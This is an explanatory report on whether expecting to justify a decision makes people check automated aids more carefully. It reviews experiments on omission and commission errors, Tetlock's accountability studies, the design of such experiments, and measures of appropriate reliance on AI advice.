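# Accountability and automation bias: does having to answer for a decision make people check the machine?

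## What automation bias and accountability are

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output as a shortcut instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the calculating and monitoring that crews used to do. Researchers have since studied it in medicine, in hiring and among people who take advice from AI systems. Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to someone else. It might reduce automation bias, because a person who expects questions about a decision has a reason to check the machine's output against other information. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have run experiments to test whether people check more when they know they will have to answer for the result, and whether the checking prevents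 errors. The first experiments involved students and airline pilots, and later ones involved users of AI advice.

### Two ways to go wrong with an aid

A decision aid is a system, rule-based or AI, that alerts a person to something or recommends what to do while the person decides. An engine monitor that displays a warning and leaves the crew to act on it is a decision aid, but an autopilot that holds the aircraft level is not, because it makes the adjustments itself.

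Suppose a pilot has a row of engine gauges, each with a normal band and a red zone, and an aid that monitors the same engine and displays a message when something needs attention. The gauges are always right, and the aid is usually right. Skitka describes a similar simulated cockpit in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on work at the University of Illinois at Chicago. The experimenters told students that their instruments were never wrong but that the aid sometimes would be. On real flight decks, instruments fail too, but this simplification makes it clear what counts as a mistake, because the pilot should always follow the gauges when they conflict with the message.

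Now suppose the oil pressure drops into the red zone on its gauge, but the aid displays no message. The pilot, who is used to getting a message when something is wrong, doesn't look at the gauge and flies on. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

On another day, the aid displays a warning that the engine is failing, and the pilot shuts the engine down even though every gauge reads normal. This is a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation when better information was available. The pilot may have acted without checking the gauges, or may have seen that they contradicted the warning and believed it anyway. Skitka counts both as commission errors and designed several later studies to tell them apart. The difference matters for any remedy, because giving pilots a reason to check the gauges helps only those who didn't check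 them.

People also make omission errors without an aid. A pilot who overlooks a red gauge may be busy or tired. Blaming the aid therefore requires showing that people miss more of the same events with an aid than without one. Skitka made that comparison and found that students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students without one, even though the aided students got more right overall.

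Automation bias also requires that better information was available. If the aircraft had no gauges, a pilot who obeyed a false warning would merely have been unlucky. Lyell and Coiera (2017) applied this condition in their review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, which included only studies in which participants could check whether the automation was correct and could do the task by hand.

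Writers differ slightly on whether automation bias is a habit or the mistakes that result from it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, a study of pilots, apply the term to errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental rule of thumb. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on health care, use it for the tendency to over-rely on automation. An experimenter can count the mistakes but has to infer the habit, and a person can make the same mistake for another reason, such as misreading a dial. This report uses "automation bias" for the habit, and "omission error" and "commission error" for the mistakes.

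### Checking, following and overriding

Verification is checking the aid's output against other available information before acting. The pilot can do this by glancing at the gauges. A doctor who gets a computerised warning about a prescription may do it by opening a drug reference, an example from *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019). *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, measured verification by the time participants spent on each level of the system, their clicks and the number of pages they visited.

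A pilot can check the gauges and still draw the wrong conclusion, or skip them and be right because the aid was right. The aid in Skitka's simulated cockpit handled 88 of 100 events correctly, so a student who only followed its prompts would have responded correctly 88 times without consulting the instruments. Skipping the check saves effort every time and can cause an error only when the aid fails, which is probably a large part of why sensible people fall into the habit. A study that counts only errors may therefore miss a change in how often people check.

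To override an aid is to decide against its recommendation. Overriding is no virtue in itself, because the aid may be right. Researchers speak of over-reliance when a person follows an aid that is wrong, and of under-reliance when a person rejects an aid that is right. With the engine warning, the possibilities are these:

| | The pilot follows the aid | The pilot overrides the aid |
|---|---|---|
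| **The aid is right** | The aid warns of a real fault and the pilot shuts the engine down (appropriate reliance) | The aid warns of a real fault and the pilot dismisses the warning (under-reliance) |
| **The aid is wrong** | The aid warns of a fault that does not exist and the pilot shuts the engine down (over-reliance, here a commission error) | The aid warns of a fault that does not exist and the pilot reads the gauges and leaves the engine running (correct override) |

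An omission error fits the same scheme if we treat the aid's silence as advice to carry on. A measure that only makes people more suspicious of the aid will move them from the table's left column to its right column in both rows. It will prevent some false shutdowns but also lead people to ignore some real fires. A pilot who verifies does better, because the gauges show which row the case belongs in.

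### Accountability and its neighbours

Accountability requires someone to whom a person expects to explain and defend their actions. If the pilot knows that the airline's chief pilot will go through the flight with her tomorrow and ask about every decision concerning the engines, she is already accountable, even though nothing has gone wrong and nobody has accused her of anything. Since accountability is a belief about what will happen later, an experimenter can try to create it with a few sentences of instruction. But one participant may ignore the instruction, while another who was never told to expect an interview may feel accountable anyway. Felt accountability is how accountable participants report feeling, regardless of their assigned condition, and it can differ a good deal from what the experimenter intended.

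*Check the box!* distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Our pilot is responsible for the engines on every flight, even if nobody ever asks her about them. Reminding people of their duty is therefore a different treatment from telling them they will have to justify their decisions in an interview, and we cannot assume that the two have the same effect. In the *Check the box!* experiment, the researchers tested the first treatment by making one group aware that the decision was their responsibility.

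Liability is a legal consequence. If the pilot shuts down a healthy engine and someone is hurt, a court may order her or her employer to pay. Blame is an observer's judgment, usually made after the event and often with knowledge of the outcome. A newspaper reader may blame the pilot without any power over her, and a court may find an airline liable when few people think anyone behaved badly.

People can anticipate having to answer for a decision before they make it, and how they prepare depends on which questions they expect. A pilot who thinks her superiors would forgive her for obeying a false warning, but not for ignoring a true one, has a reason to obey a warning regardless of what the gauges show. Defensive deference means following an aid because doing so is easier to defend, not because one believes it is right. It is the main reason to doubt that accountability always reduces automation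 bias.

Process accountability means having to answer for how a decision was reached. For example, a chief pilot might ask which instruments a pilot consulted before she shut an engine down. Outcome accountability means having to answer for whether the decision turned out right, so the chief pilot would ask only whether the engine was in fact faulty. A pilot who obeys the aid without checking, when the aid happens to be correct, satisfies outcome accountability but not process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on the management of employees, describes balancing the two as a recurring dilemma for managers in companies and public agencies. It reviews psychological experiments that favour process accountability, then discusses what those experiments leave out.

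Accountability is pre-decisional when a person learns of it before forming a judgment, as when the pilot hears before take-off that the chief pilot will interview her. It is post-decisional when the person learns of it afterwards, as when the pilot hears of the interview after she has shut the engine down. By then she has already read whichever gauges she chose to read, so the announcement can affect only what she does next, including how she describes what happened.

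### Why researchers put the two together

Airlines and regulators automated cockpits to reduce human error. As Skitka recounts, investigators had traced many aviation accidents to the crew, so the industry gave more of the work to computers, which mostly did it accurately. But when an aid is usually right, people are tempted to stop checking it. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) warned that aids employers introduced to reduce error might only be changing the types of error people made. Medicine has the same problem. Goddard and colleagues found that most research on clinical decision support, software that advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment, shows better performance overall, but that researchers often overlook the new errors the software can introduce.

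By then psychologists had some reason to think that accountability could help. In the 1980s Philip Tetlock had published experiments on human judgment that involved no machines, and Wilkins, in a later look at that work, credits accountability with reducing certain biases and promoting more complex thought. If people who expect to explain themselves rely less on first impressions of other people, they might also rely less on the first information they get from a computer. Burdick and colleagues therefore tried accountability as a "debiasing" measure against automation bias.

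The inference was reasonable but far from certain. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, the main review of the general research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) ask when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Hall (2015) lists some of the unwelcome results, including more age stereotyping and flawed appraisals of employees. Wilkins also points out that most of the earlier research concerned people dealing with other people, and considers it unclear whether the findings hold for present-day automation.

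The question is more pressing now that people take advice from AI systems on matters as serious as medical diagnosis. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with these systems. They cite an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Accountability would have to counter that reluctance by giving people a reason to make the effort.

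Bengio and colleagues also write that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. They cite a review of 40 studies by Lyell and Coiera, but its abstract ties the bias to mental workload and to how hard the aid's output is to verify, and does not mention accountability. The *International AI Safety Report* does list an experiment on the subject, *Accountability and Automation Bias* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), but cites it for other points, such as the two types of error. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues include greater human accountability among the remedies that researchers have proposed outside AI, citing Goddard and colleagues, who name an emphasis on user accountability as a mitigator. The claim may still be right, but the case for it has to come from the experiments themselves, most of which used aids much simpler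 than a present-day AI system.

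## Why expecting to justify a decision changes how people judge

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock, then a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran experiments in which participants judged defendants, essay writers and strangers' personalities. Some participants expected to explain their judgments afterwards. His results depend on conditions that a cockpit or a hospital may not meet.

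Tetlock's theory rests on two assumptions. The first, common among psychologists at the time, is that people are "cognitive misers" who make up their minds with as little effort as they can. The second, which Psych Safety's *Accountability* takes from a 1985 essay by Tetlock, is that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. A person who expects questions will therefore look for an easy way to keep that approval. Careful thought is seldom the easiest way, so the theory predicts it mainly when easier ways are unavailable.

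### Three biases that accountability reduced

A primacy effect occurs when people give early information more weight than later information of equal value. An experimenter can detect it by giving two groups the same evidence in opposite orders and comparing their average verdicts. Tetlock did this in 1983 with evidence from a murder trial. Accountability eliminated the primacy effect and improved participants' recall of the evidence, according to Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*. Psych Safety notes that this happened only when people knew, before seeing the evidence, that they would be accountable. Accountability therefore seems to have changed how people took in the evidence, rather than only what they were willing to say. People who learned about it afterward had just as much reason to sound careful, so if it changed only what people said, it should have affected them too.

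Tetlock's 1985 experiment was about the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and neglect their circumstances. In the usual test, participants read an essay arguing one side of an issue, learn that the writer was assigned that side, and estimate what the writer really believes. They tend to infer that the writer agrees with the essay, although an assigned essay is poor evidence of that. Accountable participants made this error less. Tetlock and Boettger attribute the improvement to more complex thinking, which makes people less likely to ignore the constraints on someone whose behaviour they have to explain.

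The third experiment dealt with overconfidence. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire. The participants then predicted other answers by the same people and said how confident they were. One group did not expect to justify its predictions, a second learned that it would have to before seeing the answers, and a third learned this only after seeing them. Accountability made the predictions more accurate and the confidence more realistic, and the complexity of participants' thinking statistically accounted for part of both improvements. This is the most useful of the three results for studying automation bias because the predictions had right answers.

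### Conforming, self-criticism and self-defence

Other researchers had found that accountability could have much less admirable effects. For example, negotiators who had to report back to their own side found it harder to reach a compromise. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tried to explain both kinds of result with one model. (Linda Skitka later ran the simulated-cockpit experiments.) They proposed that people who know their audience's view will move towards it, because that takes little effort. People who don't know the audience's view can't do that, so they try to anticipate objections ("preemptive self-criticism"). People who have already committed themselves to a position will put their effort into defending it ("defensive bolstering").

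To test the model, they asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They assured one group that its answers were confidential and untraceable. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a tape-recorded discussion. Some of these people knew nothing about the other participant's views, and others learned that this person was consistently liberal or conservative. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before stating their positions on a set of scales, and the other half wrote them down afterwards.

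The researchers scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, a measure from 1 to 7 of how many perspectives a person recognises and how far he or she connects them. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and stopped there scored 1. Someone who was torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing the innocent scored 3. These were the averages, with higher position scores meaning more liberal views:

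| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position stated first | Position, thoughts written first | Position, position stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who expected an audience with unknown views thought in the most complex way, but only if they wrote before stating a position. Once people had stated a position, accountability made their thinking simpler than that of people who expected no audience. People who knew the audience's views shifted their own towards them, by about 0.7 of a point for a liberal audience and 0.4 for a conservative one.

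Participants moved towards the audience's view only if they had first written down their thoughts. This surprised the researchers, who had expected conformity to be close to automatic and to appear whether or not people had time to think. The shift also became smaller when the researchers adjusted for the content of those thoughts. It seems that people imagined how the other participant saw the issue and partly persuaded themselves of that view. A pilot who expects questions from a chief pilot known to trust the aid might likewise come to find the aid convincing, without feeling that they were giving in.

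The gain in complexity was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and even the highest-scoring group averaged only 2.05. Capital punishment also has no right answer, so the experiment could measure how people thought but not whether they judged better. Evidence of better judgment has to come from the earlier experiments on the murder trial, the essay and the questionnaire.

The most worrying case for institutions is that of people already committed to a position, because institutions often start asking questions only when something has gone wrong. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which participants played decision makers responsible for a failing policy. Those who had little job security and answered to a sceptical board of directors were the most likely to commit more resources to it.

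### When accountability does nothing or makes things worse

Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review asked when accountability improves judgment. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms do not. For accountability to help, he said, people must expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done. The experiments that favour process accountability suggest that people also need to answer for their method. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) returned to the question, found two seemingly straightforward answers inadequate, and proposed a framework with several interacting factors.

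Accountability can do harm even when all of Tetlock's conditions hold. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to make predictions about people from short descriptions. In one task, participants predicted the college grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read facts that earlier raters had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert described himself as cheerful or had never dated anyone for more than two months. Half of the participants knew before they read anything to expect a recorded interview about how they had used the information.

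Irrelevant facts should not change the prediction, but they moved it towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Among students who expected no interview, the predicted grade differed from the college average of 3.0 by 0.58 points without the extra facts and by 0.32 with them. The effect was larger among accountable students, for whom the difference fell from 0.62 to 0.11. A second task, judging whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, gave the same pattern. The extra facts reduced the distance between judgments and the scale's midpoint from 2.35 points to 1.45 among people who expected no interview, and from 2.55 to 0.45 among those who expected one.

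There are two reasons to doubt that accountable students stayed near the middle of the scale just to play safe. They were no more cautious than the others when they had only the hours of study to go on, and they made more extreme predictions when the extra facts pointed to high or low grades. Their written thoughts suggest that they were trying too hard to find meaning in the facts they were given. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. Accountability led these students to use more of the information but didn't make them better at judging which of it was useful.

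Other researchers have found that accountability leaves accuracy unchanged. Ruscio (2000) studied clinical predictions by 112 people and found that accountability improved how well their confidence matched their performance under some conditions but was unrelated to accuracy. In two experiments, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) had participants learn to make numerical judgments from several cues and asked some of them to justify their answers on randomly chosen trials. The researchers expected this to hurt performance on a task that relied on remembering earlier cases and improve it on one that required weighing and combining information. Having to justify answers changed neither accuracy nor the way people reached their judgments on either task.

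Outside the laboratory, people usually know the views of those they answer to. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, ran a simulated meeting about advertising copy with account management, research and creative staff from several agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. This fits the conformity Tetlock and colleagues saw in their participants, and is a reason to be cautious about applying results from anonymous audiences to workplaces.

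For a systematic review, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) screened 6,559 records published up to 2016 and included 266 experiments from 211 studies. The experiments cover topics as varied as bargaining, auditing, job interviews and stereotyping, and the demands for justification vary just as widely, so a single average effect would be a poor guide to any particular workplace. Some of the studies involve people using tools, such as Ashton's 1992 study of justification and a mechanical aid to judgment.

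### What this predicts for a person with an aid

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes the primacy effect as "akin to automation bias". An aid's message can act as a first impression because it often arrives before the person has looked at anything else. So if accountability makes jurors give late evidence proper weight, it might make a pilot do the same with the gauges. Accountability should then help a pilot who hears of the interview before take-off and doesn't know what the chief pilot thinks of the aid. If she hears of it only after shutting down the engine, we should expect her to look for reasons why the warning was believable.

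One weakness in the comparison is that participants in the trial experiment were given all the evidence and only had to weigh it, whereas a pilot has to look for it. Pilots who see a false warning and a normal gauge together are in much the same position as those participants, and thinking harder might well save them from a commission error. But omission errors occur when there is no message, so to prevent them accountability would have to keep pilots looking at the gauges through long stretches when nothing happens. None of Tetlock's experiments tested that kind of vigilance.

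Because of the dilution effect, checking more information can also make decisions worse in some tasks. The gauges in Skitka's simulated cockpit were always right and bore directly on the decision, so students could only gain by consulting more of them. But a doctor or a recruiter has a file with many useless details. An accountable recruiter may read the whole file, find meaning in a candidate's hobbies, and reject a sound recommendation.

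Accountability may also change which mistakes people make without making them better at telling good cases from bad. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, illustrate this with forecasters who judge whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. Some mistakes are unavoidable because some countries with weapons programmes look innocent and some without them look guilty. Forecasters who read the evidence equally well may still differ in how much they require before raising the alarm. One who fears blame for missing a weapons programme will accept many false alarms. A pilot given to defensive deference would likewise obey more warnings, both true and false. Experimenters therefore have to count both misses and false alarms to tell whether accountability has improved people's judgment or only changed how much evidence they require.

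### When is a check worth the trouble?

A simple rule shows how accountability could change the decision to check. It is an illustration, not a model that anyone has fitted to data. Let r be the aid's reliability, meaning the share of cases it gets right, so that it is wrong in a share 1 − r. Let d be the chance that a check catches the error when there is one, L the cost to the person of an uncaught error, and c the cost of checking in time and effort. The person pays c on every check but avoids L only when the aid is wrong and the check reveals it. Checking therefore pays when

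(1 − r) × d × L > c.

Suppose the aid is right 94% of the time, a check catches nine errors in ten, and an uncaught error is 10 times as bad for the user as the effort of a check. If that effort counts as 1, the expected benefit of checking is 0.06 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.54, so a person who weighs only the error and the effort will skip the check. If she expects an interview, and the prospect of explaining a mistake makes it twice as bad for her, the benefit rises to 1.08, which makes checking slightly better than skipping it.

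With these numbers, the penalty for an error has to reach about 18.5 before she changes her behaviour. An instruction that raised it from 10 to 15 would have no effect, even if she took it seriously. An experiment could therefore find no effect even though accountability mattered to the participants. The rule also implies that accountability is less likely to change behaviour when the aid is better. If the aid is right 99% of the time, doubling the penalty from 10 raises the benefit of checking to only 0.18, and the penalty would have to exceed 111 before checking was worthwhile. A very reliable aid makes fewer errors, but people have less reason to look for the ones that remain.

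Accountability can do little where a check is unlikely to succeed. Cummings describes the American Patriot missile system in the Iraq war, whose operators had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution, using displays that were confusing and often incorrect. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft. If a hurried check catches only three errors in ten, the benefit of checking in the earlier example falls to 0.36, even with the doubled cost. Clearer displays or more time would help more than a warning about interviews.

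The experiments suggest that the rule leaves out two important things. It assumes that checking never does harm, but extra information can make a judgment worse, as it did for the students who read too much into Robert's cheerfulness. It also treats accountability only as higher stakes. Tetlock and colleagues report that making a task more important increased overconfidence while accountability reduced it, which suggests that the two work differently. Expecting an interview probably also leads people to imagine the questions, and a pilot who does that may read the gauges more attentively when she checks them. In the rule, that would raise d as well as L.

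### Sharing responsibility with the machine

So far we have assumed that the person expects to bear all the consequences of an uncaught error. Cummings, writing mainly about military systems, gives a reason to doubt this. She argues that people who use automated decision support may lose some of their sense of responsibility because they feel that the machine is in charge. Her argument draws on research into social loafing, the tendency of people to feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group. She suggests that a computer may become another member of the group, so that people can "cognitively offload" responsibility onto it as they would onto a colleague.

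In the rule, offloading reduces L. In the pilot example, accountability doubled her loss from an error from 10 to 20. If she feels that the aid would carry half the blame, her share of the loss falls back to 10 and the benefit of checking falls back to 0.54. Even if she put only a tenth of the blame on the aid, the benefit would be 0.97 and she would still skip the check. The numbers are invented, but they show how a small amount of offloading could cancel the effect of a large increase in accountability.

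Cummings also describes a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that an interface can put between people and the consequences of their actions. Her main example is a weapon that an operator can redirect in flight from more than a thousand miles away. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks, as evidence that distance matters. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person and 35% when they could not. An operator who barely pictures the people an error would hurt has one less reason to check the machine, regardless of what he expects his superiors to ask.

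The evidence for both ideas is indirect. Neither the research on social loafing nor Milgram's experiments involved a decision aid, and Cummings says only that people are likely to treat the computer as a group member, which needs more research. She expects accountability to come mostly from an organisation's structure and policies, and suggests designing systems so that as few people as possible take part in each decision. That would reduce loafing among colleagues, but people could still leave work to the machine.

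Telling someone that she will personally have to justify a decision should discourage her from offloading responsibility onto the aid, because it makes clear that she must answer for the decision. But if she expects her superiors to accept the aid's recommendation as an excuse, she may still defer to it to protect herself from blame.

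## How an accountability experiment is built and scored

To test these ideas, an experimenter randomly assigns people to two groups, tells one group to expect questions about its decisions, and compares the mistakes the groups make when using an automated aid. Random assignment matters because careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever anyone tells them. The conclusions an experimenter can draw depend on exactly what they tell each group and how they score the decisions.

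### What the instruction contains

Accountability is "not a single independent variable", Tetlock told Government Executive, meaning that an experimenter cannot simply switch it on or off. It covers who must answer to whom, for what, and under what ground rules. Lerner and Tetlock break down even a simple way of creating accountability in an experiment into several parts. Suppose a chief pilot sits behind our pilot during the flight. His presence alone may make her more careful. She is also identifiable if the flight record carries her name, she may expect him to evaluate her, and she may expect to explain to him why she shut an engine down. Some experiments add a reward or a penalty. An airline could introduce one of these parts without the others, for example by recording names but never asking for explanations, so it would help to know which parts change behaviour.

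Most accountability instructions combine several elements. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) had students write a one-page essay about exploring Mars and then grade it themselves. Before grading, the accountable students learned that they would explain, justify and defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with Chris Becker, supposedly a graduate student who had won prizes for writing and teaching. They also wrote their first names on every page. The other students learned that their grades were confidential and untraceable and would go to researchers at another university, and they labelled their pages with a five-digit number they chose. Accountable students graded themselves lower, at 6.31 against 6.82 on a nine-point scale. But the groups differed in whether they expected to meet someone, whether anyone could identify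 them, who would evaluate them and whether they had to give reasons, and any of these differences could have produced the gap.

The researchers tried to separate two of the parts in a later experiment with 150 students. One group expected to explain the grades they gave to Becker under their own names, another expected to explain them anonymously in writing, and a control group did not expect to explain them. The table shows the average grades the students gave on an 11-point scale and what they believed would happen. A few students skipped the questions about their beliefs.

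| Condition | Believed they would have to explain | Expected evaluation | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, named | 40 of 45 | 38 of 45 | 7.21 |
| Explain, anonymous | 28 of 49 | 33 of 49 | 7.94 |
| Nothing to explain | 16 of 44 | 21 of 44 | 8.27 |

Students who had to explain their grades anonymously did not grade themselves significantly differently from students who had nothing to explain. Sedikides and colleagues concluded that accountability had affected grades because students could be identified. The experiment didn't fully separate being identifiable from having to explain, since fewer of the anonymous students believed they would have to explain anything, but the differences in grades remained after a statistical adjustment for those beliefs. In a fourth experiment, the researchers traced accountability's effect to the expectation of being evaluated.

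It is unclear how far this result applies to decision aids. A pilot can become more modest about her flying without checking her instruments, and having to give reasons may matter more when a person must look for the evidence. But the experiment does show that an effect attributed to accountability need not come from having to give reasons.

Rewards raise the same difficulty. In a thesis on performance appraisal, *The social context of accountability*, some raters expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, while others expected a reward for accurate ones. In another thesis, *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings*, undergraduates expected to justify their ratings to one of their actual professors, who was not a neutral listener because he or she might later mark their coursework. The thesis suggests that the prospect of reward may explain the effect of Tetlock's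 usual instruction.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a hospital-scheduling game alongside a computer agent. Half of them read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The other half heard that a hard-drive fault had stopped data collection, and an unplugged drive lay beside the computer to make this believable. The accountable players gave the agent more staff, an average of 13.9 doctors, nurses and surgeons against 9.25. They may have done so because they expected to explain themselves, or the other players may have cared less about a game that nobody was recording. As a result, the agent treated more patients and the accountable players treated fewer, so the combined score hardly differed between the groups.

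### Did the participants feel accountable?

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether the treatment produced the state of mind the experimenter wanted. Wilkins asked players to rate, on a seven-point scale, how prepared they felt to justify their decisions to an interviewer. The accountable group averaged 5.55 and the control group 5.95, a nonsignificant difference in the wrong direction. He suggests that the control players felt safe from contradiction because they thought there was no record, or that the prospect of an interview had shaken the accountable players' confidence. Both explanations are plausible, because the question measures how ready people feel, not whether they expect an interview.

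The wording of a check can also hide a problem. In their first experiment, Sedikides and colleagues asked accountable students whether they believed they would have to explain their grades, and asked the others whether they believed their answers were anonymous. Everyone said yes, so the manipulation appeared to have worked perfectly, but neither question could have revealed a control participant who felt accountable anyway. In the later experiment, the researchers asked all three groups whether they believed they would have to explain their grades, and 16 of the 44 control students who answered said yes.

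An experiment finds a smaller effect when some participants don't believe what their group was meant to believe. About 89% of the named group and 36% of the control group believed they would have to explain themselves, a difference of 53 percentage points. If this belief prevents two errors per person and the instruction has no other effect, the two groups would differ by only about one error. Detecting that difference would take between three and four times as many participants as if everyone had believed what they were supposed to.

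An experimenter can try to keep the control group from feeling accountable by giving it strong assurances, as Wilkins did with his unplugged drive. But people who think their work will be discarded may stop trying, and the experiment then compares accountable people with indifferent ones. An airline wants to know what an interview adds for pilots who already have their names on the flight record and a reason to fly well. A control group that feels somewhat accountable may therefore be more realistic, even though it makes an effect harder to find.

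Researchers lose the protection of random assignment if they ignore the assigned groups and compare people who felt accountable with people who didn't. Mosier and colleagues made this comparison after finding no significant effect of assigned accountability on pilots. If researchers ask about accountability only after the task, the answers may also reflect how well people think they did.

### Doing what the experimenter seems to want

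Participants may also treat the instruction as a clue to the behaviour the experimenter hopes to see. *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings* describes an experiment in which 247 undergraduates watched videotaped scenes of four simulated subordinates and rated their work. The researchers set each subordinate's true score by choosing the mix of good and bad scenes. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing were more accurate, but accountability also made students more responsive to a hint. When the researchers said that earlier ratings had been too low, accountable students gave more favourable ratings than students who heard the same thing but did not have to justify their ratings.

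Wilkins worried that the researcher's authority might explain part of the earlier results with automation, because people tend to comply with authority figures. So he announced the interview on a slide and posed as an uninformed assistant. This removed the authority figure from the room, though the accountable players still expected to meet an expert.

Experiments on automation bias often contain hints about what the experimenter wants to see. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. A student who knows this and expects to justify herself may conclude that the experimenter wants her to catch the aid's errors. She can respond by reading the gauges, or by rejecting more of the aid's advice without checking it.

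### Fewer commission errors can mean worse decisions

Skitka scored an omission error only if a student made no response to an event the aid had failed to announce. Pressing the wrong button didn't count, because it showed that the student had noticed something. Each student had six chances to make an omission error and six to make a commission error. Skitka separately counted correct responses to the other 88 events.

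Imagine 100 yes-or-no cases in which the aid is right in 80 and wrong in 20. A control group and two accountable groups, A and B, decide them as follows:

| Group | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |
| A | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 88 |
| B | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 |

The control group makes 80 correct decisions by following 76 right recommendations and rejecting four wrong ones. Each accountable group makes half as many commission errors as the control group, so counting only those errors would make accountability look equally successful in both. Yet group A makes eight more correct decisions than the control group, while group B makes 12 fewer because it rejects 20 more right recommendations along with eight more wrong ones.

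Group B's behaviour would still be better than the control group's if a commission error (following a wrong recommendation) did more than 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (20 ÷ 8 = 2.5). Group A does better than both, however harmful each kind of error is.

Counting correct decisions exposes the difference here, but it doesn't always. Suppose an experimenter makes the aid wrong in half the cases to collect more errors, and each group still follows the same shares of right and wrong advice. The control group would now be correct 57.5% of the time and group B 65%. Group B would appear to have improved, although its members are no better at recognising bad advice. They are only more suspicious of the aid, which raises their score when the aid is often wrong. With these shares, group B beats the control group whenever the aid is right in fewer than about 62% of cases.

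### Separating sensitivity from distrust

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell better judgment from general distrust. It assumes that each recommendation gives a person some impression of how believable it is. Right recommendations usually seem more believable than wrong ones, but the two overlap. The person follows a recommendation if it seems believable enough to pass some cut-off. In the simplest version, the impressions of right and of wrong advice each form a bell curve with the same spread, and sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It can be calculated from two shares:

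sensitivity = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed).

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of one half gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones. For the three groups this yields:

- Control: z(0.95) − z(0.80) = 1.645 − 0.842 = 0.80
- Group A: z(0.95) − z(0.40) = 1.645 + 0.253 = 1.90
- Group B: z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.524 + 0.253 = 0.78

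Group A's sensitivity is more than twice the control group's. Its members find wrong advice less believable than the control group does but accept right advice just as often, as we would expect if they had started reading the gauges. Group B's sensitivity is close to the control group's, but its cut-off for accepting advice is about 1.1 standard deviations higher. Unlike the share of correct decisions, sensitivity doesn't change when the experimenter makes the aid wrong more often, as long as people keep following the same shares of right and wrong advice.

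This calculation requires knowing how many right and wrong recommendations each group received and how many of each it followed. Skitka's first study, which did not manipulate accountability, reports enough for a rough estimate. On average, students with the aid responded correctly to 83.03 of the 88 events on which it was right (94%) and followed 3.92 of its six wrong directives (65%), which gives a sensitivity of about 1.2. The figure is approximate because it comes from group averages and because a student could respond correctly to a gauge without following the aid.

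Six wrong directives are too few for a good estimate of one person's sensitivity. About 23% of the students followed all six, and their sensitivity can't be calculated directly because z of 100% is infinite. Researchers can avoid this by adding half a case to the number followed and one case to the total, but the result then depends heavily on the correction. A longer experiment would give better estimates, but people could get tired and learn how often the aid fails.

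### How researchers measure reliance on AI advice

In research on AI advice, appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. This is close to what sensitivity measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance without under-reliance. A study that did so could not distinguish group A from group B.

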